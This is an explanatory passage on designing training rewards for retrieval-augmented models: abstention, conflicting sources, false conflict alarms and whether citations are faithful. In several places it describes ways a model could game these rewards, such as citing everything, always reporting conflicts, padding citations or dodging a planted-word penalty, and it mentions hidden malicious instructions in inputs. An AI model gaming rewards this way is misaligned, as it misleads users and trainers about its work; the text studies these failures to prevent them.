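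An ordinary final-answer reward gives a model no reason to abstain, because guessing is sometimes rewarded and abstaining never is. A trainer could instead use each question twice, once with the gold evidence and once without, and reward abstention on the second version. A model that always copies P12 would then average 0.5, and so would one that always abstains. Only a model that uses P37 and V7 when they are present, and abstains when they are missing, would average 1. Copying P12 would still earn full marks on the original version, so only the version without evidence discourages it.

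Rewards for abstention differ in how much they check. *GRACE* (2026) first checks whether the model made the right choice between answering from the evidence and not using it. If the model was right to use the evidence, the program compares the wording of its quoted evidence and its answer with the references. The evidence score is based on the best match with any one gold passage, so quoting P37 without V7 could earn full evidence credit. If the model was right not to use the evidence, the program does not check what it wrote.

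In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) also reward the model for identifying what is missing. In the pump case, "I can't answer" would earn a smaller reward than "The report gives no pump count for the end of 2024." This makes it harder to earn full credit by refusing without reading. They report that their 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1, and still did well on answerable ones.

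Visual tasks add other reasons to abstain. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) lists five for questions about indoor scenes: missing information, ambiguous references, false assumptions, subjective preferences and limits on what the agent can do. Only missing information corresponds to removing the gold evidence. A trainer who removes that evidence from a video also has to hide the cut. If the meeting jumped from 31:10 to 31:40, a model could learn to abstain whenever it saw a gap. Replacing the half minute with other footage from the same meeting would avoid this, as long as the new footage contains no mention of the pumps.

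## When the sources disagree

Two sources conflict when both address the question and cannot both be right. A distractor such as P12 doesn't create a conflict, because its figure is for 2023 and so doesn't address the question. The table on P37 and the engineer's remark in V7 both address the question, but they don't conflict because both can be right.

To create a real conflict, suppose the input also contains a press note, N1, dated 20 January 2025, which states that all 12 pumps were running at the end of 2024. The meeting took place on 6 January, so the engineer's statement and the note are both about the same earlier day, and one of them must be wrong.

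### Kinds of disagreement

| Kind | Invented example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated source | A web page from October 2024 says that 12 pumps are in service. | Use the later source, and perhaps mention the older number. |
| Ambiguous question | "How many pumps did the plant have?" could mean 12 installed or 10 in service. | Ask which is meant, or give both numbers and explain them. |
| Error or misinformation | N1 says that all 12 were running. | Discount the wrong source. |
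| Difference of opinion | Two engineers disagree about whether 10 pumps are enough. | Report both views without taking a side. |
| Input against memory | The model recalls from training that the plant had 14 pumps. | Follow the input, and mention the difference if it matters. |
| One form against another | A caption gives 12 pumps in service, but its chart shows 10. | Flag the mismatch. |

The first four rows adapt a classification of search results from *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). The paper puts ambiguous questions under "complementary information", which it separates from differences of opinion by asking whether one person could agree with all the sources at once. Complementary sources don't conflict under the strict definition, but a model has to read them closely to tell. The last two rows classify disagreements by location rather than cause, so they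 can overlap with the others. For example, a caption may contradict its chart because someone updated only one of them.

A model that mistakes the kind of disagreement can give a wrong answer. Preferring the later source makes sense when the fact changed between the two dates. N1 is two weeks later than the meeting, but both describe 31 December, so its date is no reason to trust it more. A model that treats N1 as an update will answer 12.

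### Three answers to the pump question

Nothing in the input proves the press note wrong, so the task needs a rule. If the prompt gives maintenance staff precedence over press material on the state of equipment, the answer is still 10. Without such a rule, the best response would report both accounts and say that someone needs to check.

| Response | Answer | Both sides cited | Reason for the preference |
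|---|---|---|---|
| E: "Ten. The plant had 12 pumps (P37) and two were out (V7)." | right | no | none |
| F: "The engineer's account leaves 10 (P37, V7), but a press note says all 12 were running (N1). The note is an update, so the answer is 12." | wrong | yes | stated, but breaks the rule |
| G: "Ten. The plant had 12 pumps (P37) and two were out (V7). A press note says all 12 were running (N1), but it appears to be wrong, and maintenance staff take precedence." | right | yes | stated, and follows the rule |

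A final-answer reward gives E and G the same score. E would also score well on citations, since P37 and V7 together establish everything it claims. But a reader who later finds the press note can't tell whether the model took it into account. F identifies the conflict and cites both sides, but resolves it wrongly. It would still pass a check that only searches for the number 10.

### Why one reference answer is not enough

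Cattan and colleagues' benchmark, CONFLICTS, has 458 search queries with an average of 9.2 results each. Two expert annotators labeled the kind of conflict for each query, and a third reviewed the label. 228 of the queries have a single correct answer. The rest are ambiguous or contested, so a reward based on one reference answer would penalise good responses to them.

A response that includes the correct answer can still mishandle conflicting sources. Responding to a query about when the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out, one response gave the right date, 4 April 2017, but then added that the season was released on 30 May, citing a source that had the date wrong. Cattan and colleagues count this as a failure because the response should have ignored the mistaken source. Gemini 2.5 Flash included the correct answer in 92.1% of the cases that had one, but it handled the sources as expected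 in only 65.7% of all cases.

They then tested whether telling a model about the kinds of conflict helps. In one set-up, the model predicted the kind, then answered with that prediction in its prompt. In another, it received the full list of kinds and predicted the kind and answered at the same time. A third set-up gave it the correct kind. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned on, responded as expected.

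| Kind | Queries | Ordinary prompt | Kind predicted first | List of kinds in prompt | Correct kind given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | 78.4% | 74.7% | 71.0% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 78.1% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false source | 67 | 74.2% | 75.8% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions | 115 | 36.2% | 73.3% | 69.8% | 87.9% |

When the model first predicted the kind of conflict, its overall score rose from 68.3% to 76.6%. Improvement on contested questions accounts for all of this gain and offset a slight decline on consistent sources. Results for outdated and false sources barely changed, so asking the model to think about conflict did little for a case like N1. Even when Cattan and colleagues gave the model the correct kind, it mishandled about one in five outdated or false sources.

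### How well models recognise conflicts in text

Models have improved only moderately at identifying the kind of conflict. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reran the classification on 406 of the queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 70.0% of them correctly, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Removing the publication dates from the search results made no significant difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 69.1% of the outdated cases with dates and 67.3% without. Khatri and colleagues suggest that the models recognise old information from clues in its content, such as the word "former". A model could therefore name the right kind of disagreement without comparing any dates, and it might do badly when neither text contains such a clue, as with N1.

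The original benchmark has only five cases of misinformation, so Khatri and colleagues made more. They took 96 queries whose sources agreed and had a model rewrite one source per query to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 52.1% of the altered sets and 3.1% of the unaltered sets as misinformation. The unaltered sets had no rewritten source, so Gemini could have detected some of the altered sets from the style of the rewritten text instead of the contradiction.

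Several kinds of disagreement can also occur together. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents RAMDocs, a set of 500 queries, each with one to three valid answers and up to two documents with a planted error. One query asks for Michael Jordan's year of birth. The documents give 1963 for the basketball player, 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a fabricated 1998. A good response gives the first two years, says which man each belongs to, and leaves out the third. The best standard method tested, using Llama 3.3 70B, scored only 32.6% on exact match.

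They also varied how many documents supported each valid answer, and the standard methods got worse as the support became more uneven. Counting sources is generally a poor rule. If three news sites copied the press note, four sources would give 12 and only the engineer would contradict them, but the copies would add no new evidence.

Professional documents are a closer match for the pump report. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) plants 73 numerical conflicts in the document collections of 11 due-diligence tasks, in which agents look for problems in a company's papers. It creates each conflict by changing a recurring number in some documents but not others. A report passes only if it flags the discrepancy, says that someone needs to reconcile the figures, and describes the numbers accurately. This is a good standard for the pump question when the prompt gives no rule, because it doesn't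 require the model to choose between the figures.

### When the input contradicts the model's memory

Whether a model follows a document or its own memory depends heavily on how convincing the document is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. In one, researchers only swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, the false passage was fluent and coherent, and models followed it 96% of the time.

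Current models also often follow a false document without mentioning the conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) took 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health and kept the 86 that each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. They then gave the models a document that argued for a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test on these questions and two older sets, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. The models adopted the wrong answer in most cases on all but one set.

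Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. A reward therefore has to check the final response. If it also counted the reasoning, a model could earn full credit without telling the user about the conflict.

In a second test, Luo and colleagues embedded the false documents in realistic requests, such as drafting a leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. Training models on absurd claims would therefore mostly reinforce a skill they already have.

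No fixed preference between the input and the model's memory suits every case. A model should follow the input when a company's new accounts contradict figures it learned two years ago, but not when someone uploads a document with a false dosage. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that methods that always follow the input do very badly when it is wrong, while a method that relies on memory gains nothing when the input is right. It proposes estimating how reliable the input is and how confident the model is, and showing both answers when the estimates don't clearly favor one. But when two documents disagreed, its system stated the conflict in only 38.8% of cases with one model and 30.5% with another.

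Reinforcement learning can change whether a model relies on the supplied text or its own knowledge when the two disagree. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) adds terms to GRPO that make the model rely more on its own knowledge. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on three sets of questions where the supplied text was wrong or mixed.

| Method | NC-MR | NC-MC | NC-QA |
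|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.5% | 19.8% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with supplied text | 57.6% | 46.5% | 62.5% |
| GRPO with added terms | 89.6% | 79.6% | 66.0% |

These figures cover only questions that the model could answer correctly without any text. A model that ignored the text would score close to 100% on them, so they need to be read alongside the results on reliable text, where the paper reports stable performance. Neither measure shows whether the model told the user about the disagreement.

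### When a picture contradicts the text or the sound

Models have more trouble noticing a conflict between a text and an image than one between two texts or two images. In *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) took 500 photographs with questions and made contradictory evidence for each, both as a text and as a generated image. This let them present the same sort of contradiction as two texts, two images, or one of each. Models mentioned the conflict up to about 90% of the time when it was between two texts or two images, but the rate fell as low as 3% for one text and one image. These two extremes probably come from different models, since the largest reported drop is 65%.

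Models detected conflicts between two images about as easily as conflicts between two texts, so poor vision doesn't explain why they did worse when a text conflicted with an image. Wu and colleagues blame uneven attention, because the text contributed more to the model's internal computation than the image did. Increasing attention to the neglected modality improved detection by 18 points. Asking the models to report conflicts also helped, but they still did worse on text-image conflicts. The researchers tested GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian, which are now old.

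Newer evidence from scientific papers suggests that the problem persists. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) tested six models on 31 full manuscripts, in each of which a human reviewer had documented a contradiction between a figure and the text. Models that received the text alone never identified contradictions visible only in the figure. When they received images of the pages and the name of the figure to check, they identified these contradictions 15.8% of the time. A general instruction to look for inconsistencies did not help.

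Of the study's 1,445 open-ended reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure, but the models often discussed it without noticing what was wrong with it. A reward for naming the right location would give these reviews credit, so it can't replace a check on whether the response states the contradiction. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only 31 manuscripts.

Text inside a picture can also override the rest of the picture. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026) adds misleading text to photographs of places. In one of its tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 35.2% of the altered pictures as inconsistent, and GPT-4o-mini recognised only 13.9%. When asked to name the country, Gemini followed the false text 37.7% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 56.8%. In the pump meeting, a slide reading "12 of 12 running" could likewise override what the engineer says aloud.

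*SVHalluc* (2026) finds that models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni recognise speech well but can't reliably combine it with what the video shows. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tests cases in which the sound and the image support different answers. In 67 of 260 such cases, the original model answered from the image, while a repaired version and a version trained with reinforcement learning both answered from the audio. In another case, the latter two versions correctly described a violin melody but still answered from the image.

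The improved models learned to answer from the audio, which is correct when the question is about what someone said. If the question is how many pumps were running, the response also needs to mention that the slide shows a different number.

### Turning conflict handling into a reward

To reward good handling, a trainer has to store more than an answer with each question. The record needs the items on each side of the conflict, the kind of conflict and the resolution that the rule requires. The reward can then check four things:

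- whether the response reports the conflict
- whether it cites at least one item from each side
- whether it names the right kind
- whether its conclusion follows the rule

A program can do the second check by comparing item numbers, and it can do the third if the model has to choose from a fixed list. The first and last checks usually need a verifier.

| Check | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict reported | 0 | 1 | 1 |
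| Both sides cited | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kind named | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conclusion follows the rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

A simple average would reward F, with its wrong answer, more than E. One way to avoid this is to give credit for the first three checks only if the conclusion is right. If $a$ is the score for the conclusion and $h$ is the average of the other three, the reward could be

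$$r = a\,(0.7 + 0.3h)$$

which has the same form as the rubric and entity rewards for search agents. E then gets 0.7, F gets 0 and G gets 1. If four of the eight responses in a group are like E and four are like G, this reward gives G an advantage of 1 and E an advantage of −1, where a final-answer reward would give both 0.

The right conclusion is the later number when one source is outdated, but a fair account of both sides when the sources differ in opinion. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) checks only whether a response detects the contradiction. In its example, a memo sets an event for 28 October and a website notice moves it to 29 October. A response gets 0 if it adopts the memo's date and 1 if it reports the contradiction. But the user also needs to know that the notice replaces the memo.

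Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) test the conclusion better in *From Evidence to Judgment*. They count an answer only if the response adopts it as its own conclusion, so quoting it or attributing it to a source doesn't count. F mentions 10 but concludes 12, so it would fail. They separately score whether the model answered or refused correctly, whether it handled the kind of conflict as expected, and whether its claims have cited support.

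Mishra and colleagues also trained four models to judge each document and name the kind of conflict before answering. With the shortest prompt, these models did better on all four measures than models trained on the answers alone. The study used supervised fine-tuning on fewer than a thousand examples, so the result supports teaching the intermediate steps but doesn't test rewarding them. Little published work on reinforcement learning seems to reward a model for reporting a conflict between sources and resolving it by a rule.

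#### Scoring each claim against each source

Another possible reward works without a stored kind. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split a response into claims and have a model label every source as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. If $D^+$ is the set of supporting sources for a claim and $D^-$ the set of contradicting ones, the claim is in conflict when neither set is empty. One of their two scores is the share of claims in conflict. The other averages this ratio over all claims:

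$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}$$

Lower is better for both. V7 and N1 disagree on the claim "Two pumps were out of service at the end of 2024", so its ratio is 1/2. A source also counts as support if it backs only part of a claim. Both sources therefore support "The engineer says two were out, but a press note says all 12 were running", and its ratio is 0.

This score works well for differences of opinion, where a response should present both views, but poorly for errors. G's conclusion that ten pumps were in service contradicts N1, so the score penalizes a response for stating it firmly, even though the rule requires that. A model trained on this score alone could score highest by reporting who said what and never reaching a conclusion. Adding three copies of the press note would also raise the ratio for the claim about two pumps from 1/2 to 4/5.

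The labels seem fairly reliable. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method recognised 90.1% of 1,280 conflicts and found no conflict in 97.7% of 1,013 claims without one. The second figure fell to 83.5% on contested questions from the web, so false alarms were more common on natural disagreements than on planted ones. Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the errors and traced 28 to mistakes in the reference labels.

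#### How much the judge matters

Judging whether a response handled a conflict properly is less settled than judging whether a citation supports a claim. Khatri and colleagues repeated Cattan and colleagues' experiment with the same answering model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two judges. The table shows the share of responses the judges accepted.

| Kind given to the model | Original study | Rerun, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Rerun, Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge |
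|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Predicted | 75.1% | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| Correct | 88.0% | 95.3% | 96.8% |

The rerun covers slightly fewer queries, but that can't explain the 22-point difference in the first row. Predicting the kind helped a little with one judge and made no significant difference with the other. The first judge agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 answers, but about 90% of the answers were acceptable, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed nearly as often. A trainer should test a judge on equal numbers of good and bad responses.

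### Reporting conflicts that do not exist

The most serious objection to these rewards is that they could teach a model to report conflicts that don't exist. If every training question contains a conflict, the model can earn the reward by always reporting one, without checking. It might then wrongly tell the user that P37 and V7 contradict each other, or that P12 casts doubt on the 2024 figure.

Some of this already happens without training. In Cattan and colleagues' experiment, listing the kinds of conflict in the prompt lowered correct behavior on consistent sources from 78.4% to 71.0%, a drop of about 12 of the 161 queries. In a sample of failures they read, models often hedged or gave several answers where one would do. Luo and colleagues also saw models occasionally report a conflict with a document that was meant to be correct, though they think some of these documents may have contained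 imprecise statements.

Multimodal inputs can also make sources appear to disagree. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on the same information given as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two, and none of them answered consistently. If a model receives both the extracted text of P37 and a picture of the page, it could misread the 12 in the picture as 17 and report a mismatch that isn't there.

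False alarms matter most when real conflicts are rare. Khatri and colleagues planted a false source in some sets and left others clean. Gemini 3.8 Flash assigned a label other than "no conflict" to 71.9% of the sets with a false source and 25.0% of the clean ones. If one question in ten had a false source, the model would flag about 72 real cases and 225 clean ones in 1,000 questions, so three quarters of its alarms would be false. This is a worst case, because those labels include complementary information, which is not much of a warning. If only the label "misinformation" counts, the model would flag 52 real cases and 28 clean ones.

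*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) gives a bound that shows the cost of both mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the share of inputs with unreliable sources, $\alpha$ the share of those that the detector misses, $\gamma$ its false-alarm rate and $e$ the error rate of the responses it treats as conflicts. The added error is at most

$$\rho\alpha + e\,\big[\rho(1-\alpha) + (1-\rho)\gamma\big]$$

With the higher figures above, this is 0.028 + 0.297$e$. Most of the second term comes from clean inputs, so reducing false alarms would help more than detecting more conflicts, unless the model handles suspected conflicts almost perfectly.

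#### Consistent controls

The remedy is to include questions whose sources agree, and to penalise responses that report a conflict on them. For these questions, $h$ in the reward above would be 1 if the response reports no conflict and 0 if it does. A model that always reports a conflict, and handles real conflicts well, would then average 0.85 on an even mix of the two kinds of question, compared with 1 for a model that handles conflicts equally well but reports them only when they exist.

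The size of the penalty determines how sure the model should be before it speaks up. If a correct report earns $b$, a false one costs $c$, and the model puts the probability of a conflict at $p$, reporting pays when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

When $b$ and $c$ are equal, the threshold is 1/2. If a missed conflict is three times as bad as a false alarm, $b$ should be three times $c$, and the threshold falls to 1/4. Without controls, the penalty never applies, so the model should always report a conflict. Rewards for abstaining need similar tuning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy.

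The controls have to be difficult. A set of documents that all give the same number teaches little, because the model can pass by checking whether the numbers match. P37 with V7 is a better control, since 12 and 10 look contradictory until the model works out what each number counts. P12 is also a better control, because the year explains the difference. The best control for the press note is a second version of it stating that 10 of the 12 pumps were running.

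Both versions of the note should go through the same editing. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a benchmark of conflicting Chinese and English documents. The planted conflicts followed templates, so a simple rule-based program could solve the benchmark perfectly. When the researchers reworded the documents to remove those cues, their method did worse than a single prompt to a language model. Rewarding a model on the original data would have taught it to recognise the templates.

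Naturally occurring conflicts avoid this problem but are scarce. *WikiContradict* (2024) has 253 examples, based on contradictions that Wikipedia editors marked. *CLASH* (2025), which pairs photographs with contradictory captions, has about 15,000 training examples because a program generated them. A trainer could train mostly on planted conflicts and keep the natural ones for testing, to see whether the skill carries over.

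Someone also has to check the controls for real conflicts. If the maker of the pump task had never noticed the press note, the question would count as a control with the answer 10. G would then lose credit for reporting a real contradiction, and E would get full marks for leaving it out.

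## Whether the cited evidence was used

A citation can match the gold list and support its claim without affecting the answer. In response D from the first section, the model took 10 from P12 and added citations to P37 and V7 afterwards. Evidence use is causal, meaning that the model used the cited material if its answer would have changed had that material been different.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source was also in the model's input and had a causal effect on the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model settles on an answer first and then looks for a passage that agrees. For example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany might cite a page that names Berlin as the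 capital, which is correct but unfaithful. It might also cite a page about Berlin's nightlife, which only shares a word with the answer.

By this definition, only A of the four responses in the first section has faithful citations.

Some systems write the answer first and look for sources in a separate step. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, which is slightly too strong, because the second step can still happen to cite the source the system used to write the answer.

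### Planting the answer's words elsewhere

If a citation shows where an answer came from, adding irrelevant text elsewhere shouldn't change the citation when the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages. They then added a short phrase for which the model had cited a source to the end of a different passage and ran the model again.

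When the altered passage came from a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for relevant passages it had not cited before and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still in its input.

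They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same base model, mainly with rewards for correct answers. The table shows how often each model's citation moved to a retrieved passage it had not cited before.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
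| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three sets use Wikipedia. The paper puts the base model's rate on them at one in seven, but the pooled count is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Training on correct answers did not measurably reduce the rate. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. The only statistically clear change was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth. Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages, though the agents had learned to search for their own.

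The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another statement. Without any planted words, the base model cited these passages 100% of the time, because the experiment had selected passages that the model already cited. With planted words, it cited the altered passage somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, so this high rate doesn't show that the planted words led to the citations. Wallat and colleagues ran no such control, which makes their 55% harder to interpret.

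A model that moves its citation to the passage with the planted words may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage now contains part of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. The test also can't show that the answer came from memory. If a tester added "two were out from November" to P20, the maintenance policy, and the model then cited P20 instead of V7, that would reveal careless citing, but the model might still have got the number from the engineer.

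Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the test in training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words. They have not tried it. Since they always add the words at the end of a passage, a model could learn to avoid the penalty by ignoring the last few words of every passage.

### How one model decides to cite

Research on a model's internals suggests why citations move so easily. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which of them changed how likely the model was to open a citation bracket rather than end the sentence.

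The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal values at the answer were not among those that most affected this decision. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model can choose its citations through a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. Their main analysis covers short factual questions with one document each, so it can't show how a model chooses among 80 items.

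They also argue that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a citation is faithful. That is true of any single response, but rerunning the model on a changed input does provide evidence.

### Deleting, isolating and changing the evidence

Three main tests check whether a model used the evidence it cited. A necessity test deletes the cited material and measures whether the answer becomes less likely. A sufficiency test keeps only the cited material and measures whether the answer stays likely. A substitution test changes a fact in the cited material and checks whether the answer changes to match.

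The table shows how they apply to the pump case if the model behind A always combines P37 and V7 and the models behind B and D always copy P12.

| Test | A, citing P37 and V7 | B, citing P12 | D, citing P37 and V7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the cited items | no answer | no answer | 10 |
| Keep only the cited items | 10 | 10 | no answer |
| Change the cited number | 13 (P37 changed from 12 to 15) | 9 (P12 changed from 10 to 9) | 10 (P37 changed from 12 to 15) |

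D fails all three tests, as it should. B passes all three even though its page is about the wrong year, so these tests can't replace a check on whether the citation supports the claim.

Real models are less rigid than this. If a tester deletes P37 and V7, the model behind A might find P12 and still answer 10, which would make its evidence look unnecessary. If the tester keeps only P37 and V7, the model behind D might do the subtraction for the first time, which would make its citations look sufficient. Passing a sufficiency test therefore shows that a model can reach the answer from the cited material, but not that it originally did so. A model that has memorized the answer from training would pass with any citation.

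As with distractors, a tester learns more by changing a number than by deleting it. If the table's 12 is changed to 15, the model's answer should be 13. If the engineer's "two" is changed to "three" instead, the answer should be 9. A model that gives the right answer in both cases is almost certainly subtracting one number from the other. The tester has to change every copy of the number, or the copies will conflict and the model may correctly point that out.

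The edited report can also serve as a second training question. An ordinary final-answer reward then gives 0 to a model that copies P12. This encourages the model to use the right evidence but doesn't check its citations, so a model that used P37 and V7 but cited P12 would still earn the full reward.

### SelfCite

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built a reward from the necessity and sufficiency tests. Let $C$ be the whole input, $r$ a statement in the response, and $E$ the sentences that the model cites for it. The necessity score is how much the statement's log-probability falls when a program removes $E$:

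$$\text{drop} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The sufficiency score is how well the log-probability holds up when only $E$ remains:

$$\text{hold} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

The reward is their sum, in which the terms for the whole input cancel:

$$R = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

All the probabilities come from the model that wrote the response, whereas the rewards for quotations and notes in earlier sections used a separate verifier. A verifier's probabilities can show that evidence is informative, but not that another model relied on it.

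Suppose a model mostly relies on P12 for "Ten pumps were in service" but can also subtract. The rewards for four possible citations, using invented probabilities, would be as follows.

| Items cited | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P37, V7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.15 |
| P12 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| P37, V7, P12 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2.89 |
| All 80 items | 0.8 | 0.01 | 4.38 |

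The reward is higher for citing P12 than for citing the gold evidence. Citing P12 accurately reflects what this model relied on, but it sends the reader to the wrong page. The reward is highest when the model cites everything, so it needs a limit on length. Chuang and colleagues discard any candidate that cites more than 384 tokens, unless it is a single sentence.

The experiments start from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on about 45,000 examples of cited answers. For each statement, the model samples ten lists of sentence numbers, and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. A second version avoids this extra work at test time by training on 2,000 pairs of responses, one with the original citations and one with the improved ones. The training method, SimPO, makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The table shows results on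 LongBench-Cite, which covers five datasets of questions and summaries.

| Method | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| SimPO | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| SimPO, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |

On HotpotQA, one of the five datasets, choosing the best of ten candidates by the necessity score alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6. Using the sufficiency score alone raised it to 67.0, and using both raised it to 68.8.

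The improved citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so in a first version of the training the model learned to produce longer citations. They grew to 153 tokens, and F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues then padded the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences so that length no longer distinguished them from the improved ones, and F1 rose to 71.5.

These results show that a reward based on use can improve how well the cited text supports the model's statements. LongBench-Cite has GPT-4o judge that support, so the results don't show whether the citations also became more faithful. A substitution test before and after training would have measured faithfulness more directly.

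SelfCite also does little to change how the model reaches its answer. The model writes each statement before its citation, and both responses in a training pair contain the same statements. Answer correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8. Response D could be repaired by making it cite P12 or by making the model use P37 and V7, but SelfCite trains only the first kind of repair.

### Random deletions

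SelfCite builds on *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the input instead of the model's own citations. ContextCite looks for the sources that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a table, for example, the method should identify the table.

The simplest approach would delete each source in turn, but that takes one run per source. ContextCite instead keeps or deletes every source at random, with equal probability, and records how likely the original response is with what remains. After a number of such runs, a program fits a linear model:

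$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_{j} w_j v_j$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the response, $v_j$ is 1 if source $j$ is still in the input and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the source's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most scores to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the input, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

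Random deletion also works better with duplicate evidence. If the maintenance log on P51 records the same two removals as V7, deleting V7 alone may change nothing, but random deletion sometimes deletes both. Suppose deleting every copy of a fact lowers the left side of the formula by 4, and one remaining copy is enough to prevent this.

| Copies of the fact | Effect of deleting one copy alone | Average effect of one copy under random deletion |
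|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

With many copies, each one's effect becomes too small to detect, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may then fit badly. SelfCite has a different problem with duplicates, because its necessity score rises sharply only once the model cites every copy. In the pump case, this encourages the model to add P12 to a citation that is already good, since the answer 10 stays likely as long as P12 remains in the context.

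Both methods can also miss evidence that affects a statement through an earlier one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, so it stays likely even without the source. Similarly, once Response A contains "12 installed" and "two taken out", the model can conclude 10 without the report or the video. A tester therefore has to score the two earlier statements or have the model answer again from the beginning.

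With 256 deletions per response, ContextCite scored 68.9 on LongBench-Cite, about ten points below the best SelfCite result. The benchmark gives no credit for identifying a source that the model used but misread, so the lower score doesn't prove that ContextCite is worse at finding what a model used.

### Blanking part of an image

Deleting evidence can create an input unlike anything the model saw in training. If a tester covers the row for installed pumps with a white box, the answer may become less likely because the page looks damaged, not because the row is missing. Similarly, removing a sentence from text can change what "he" refers to in the next one.

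*Evidence-RL* (2026) tests whether an answer depends on the region that should contain the evidence. It changes the model's internal representation of that region and measures how much less likely the answer becomes, then does the same for other regions of equal area. Suppose the evidence should be in a table row, and the answer's log-likelihood falls by 1.5 when the row's representation is changed and by an average of 0.3 for the other regions. The difference of 1.2 is the part of the fall that is specific to the row. The method uses this margin in a GRPO reward.

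*CFPO* (2026) replaces the image tokens that received the most attention with the average of all the image tokens. This stays closer to normal input than random noise would.

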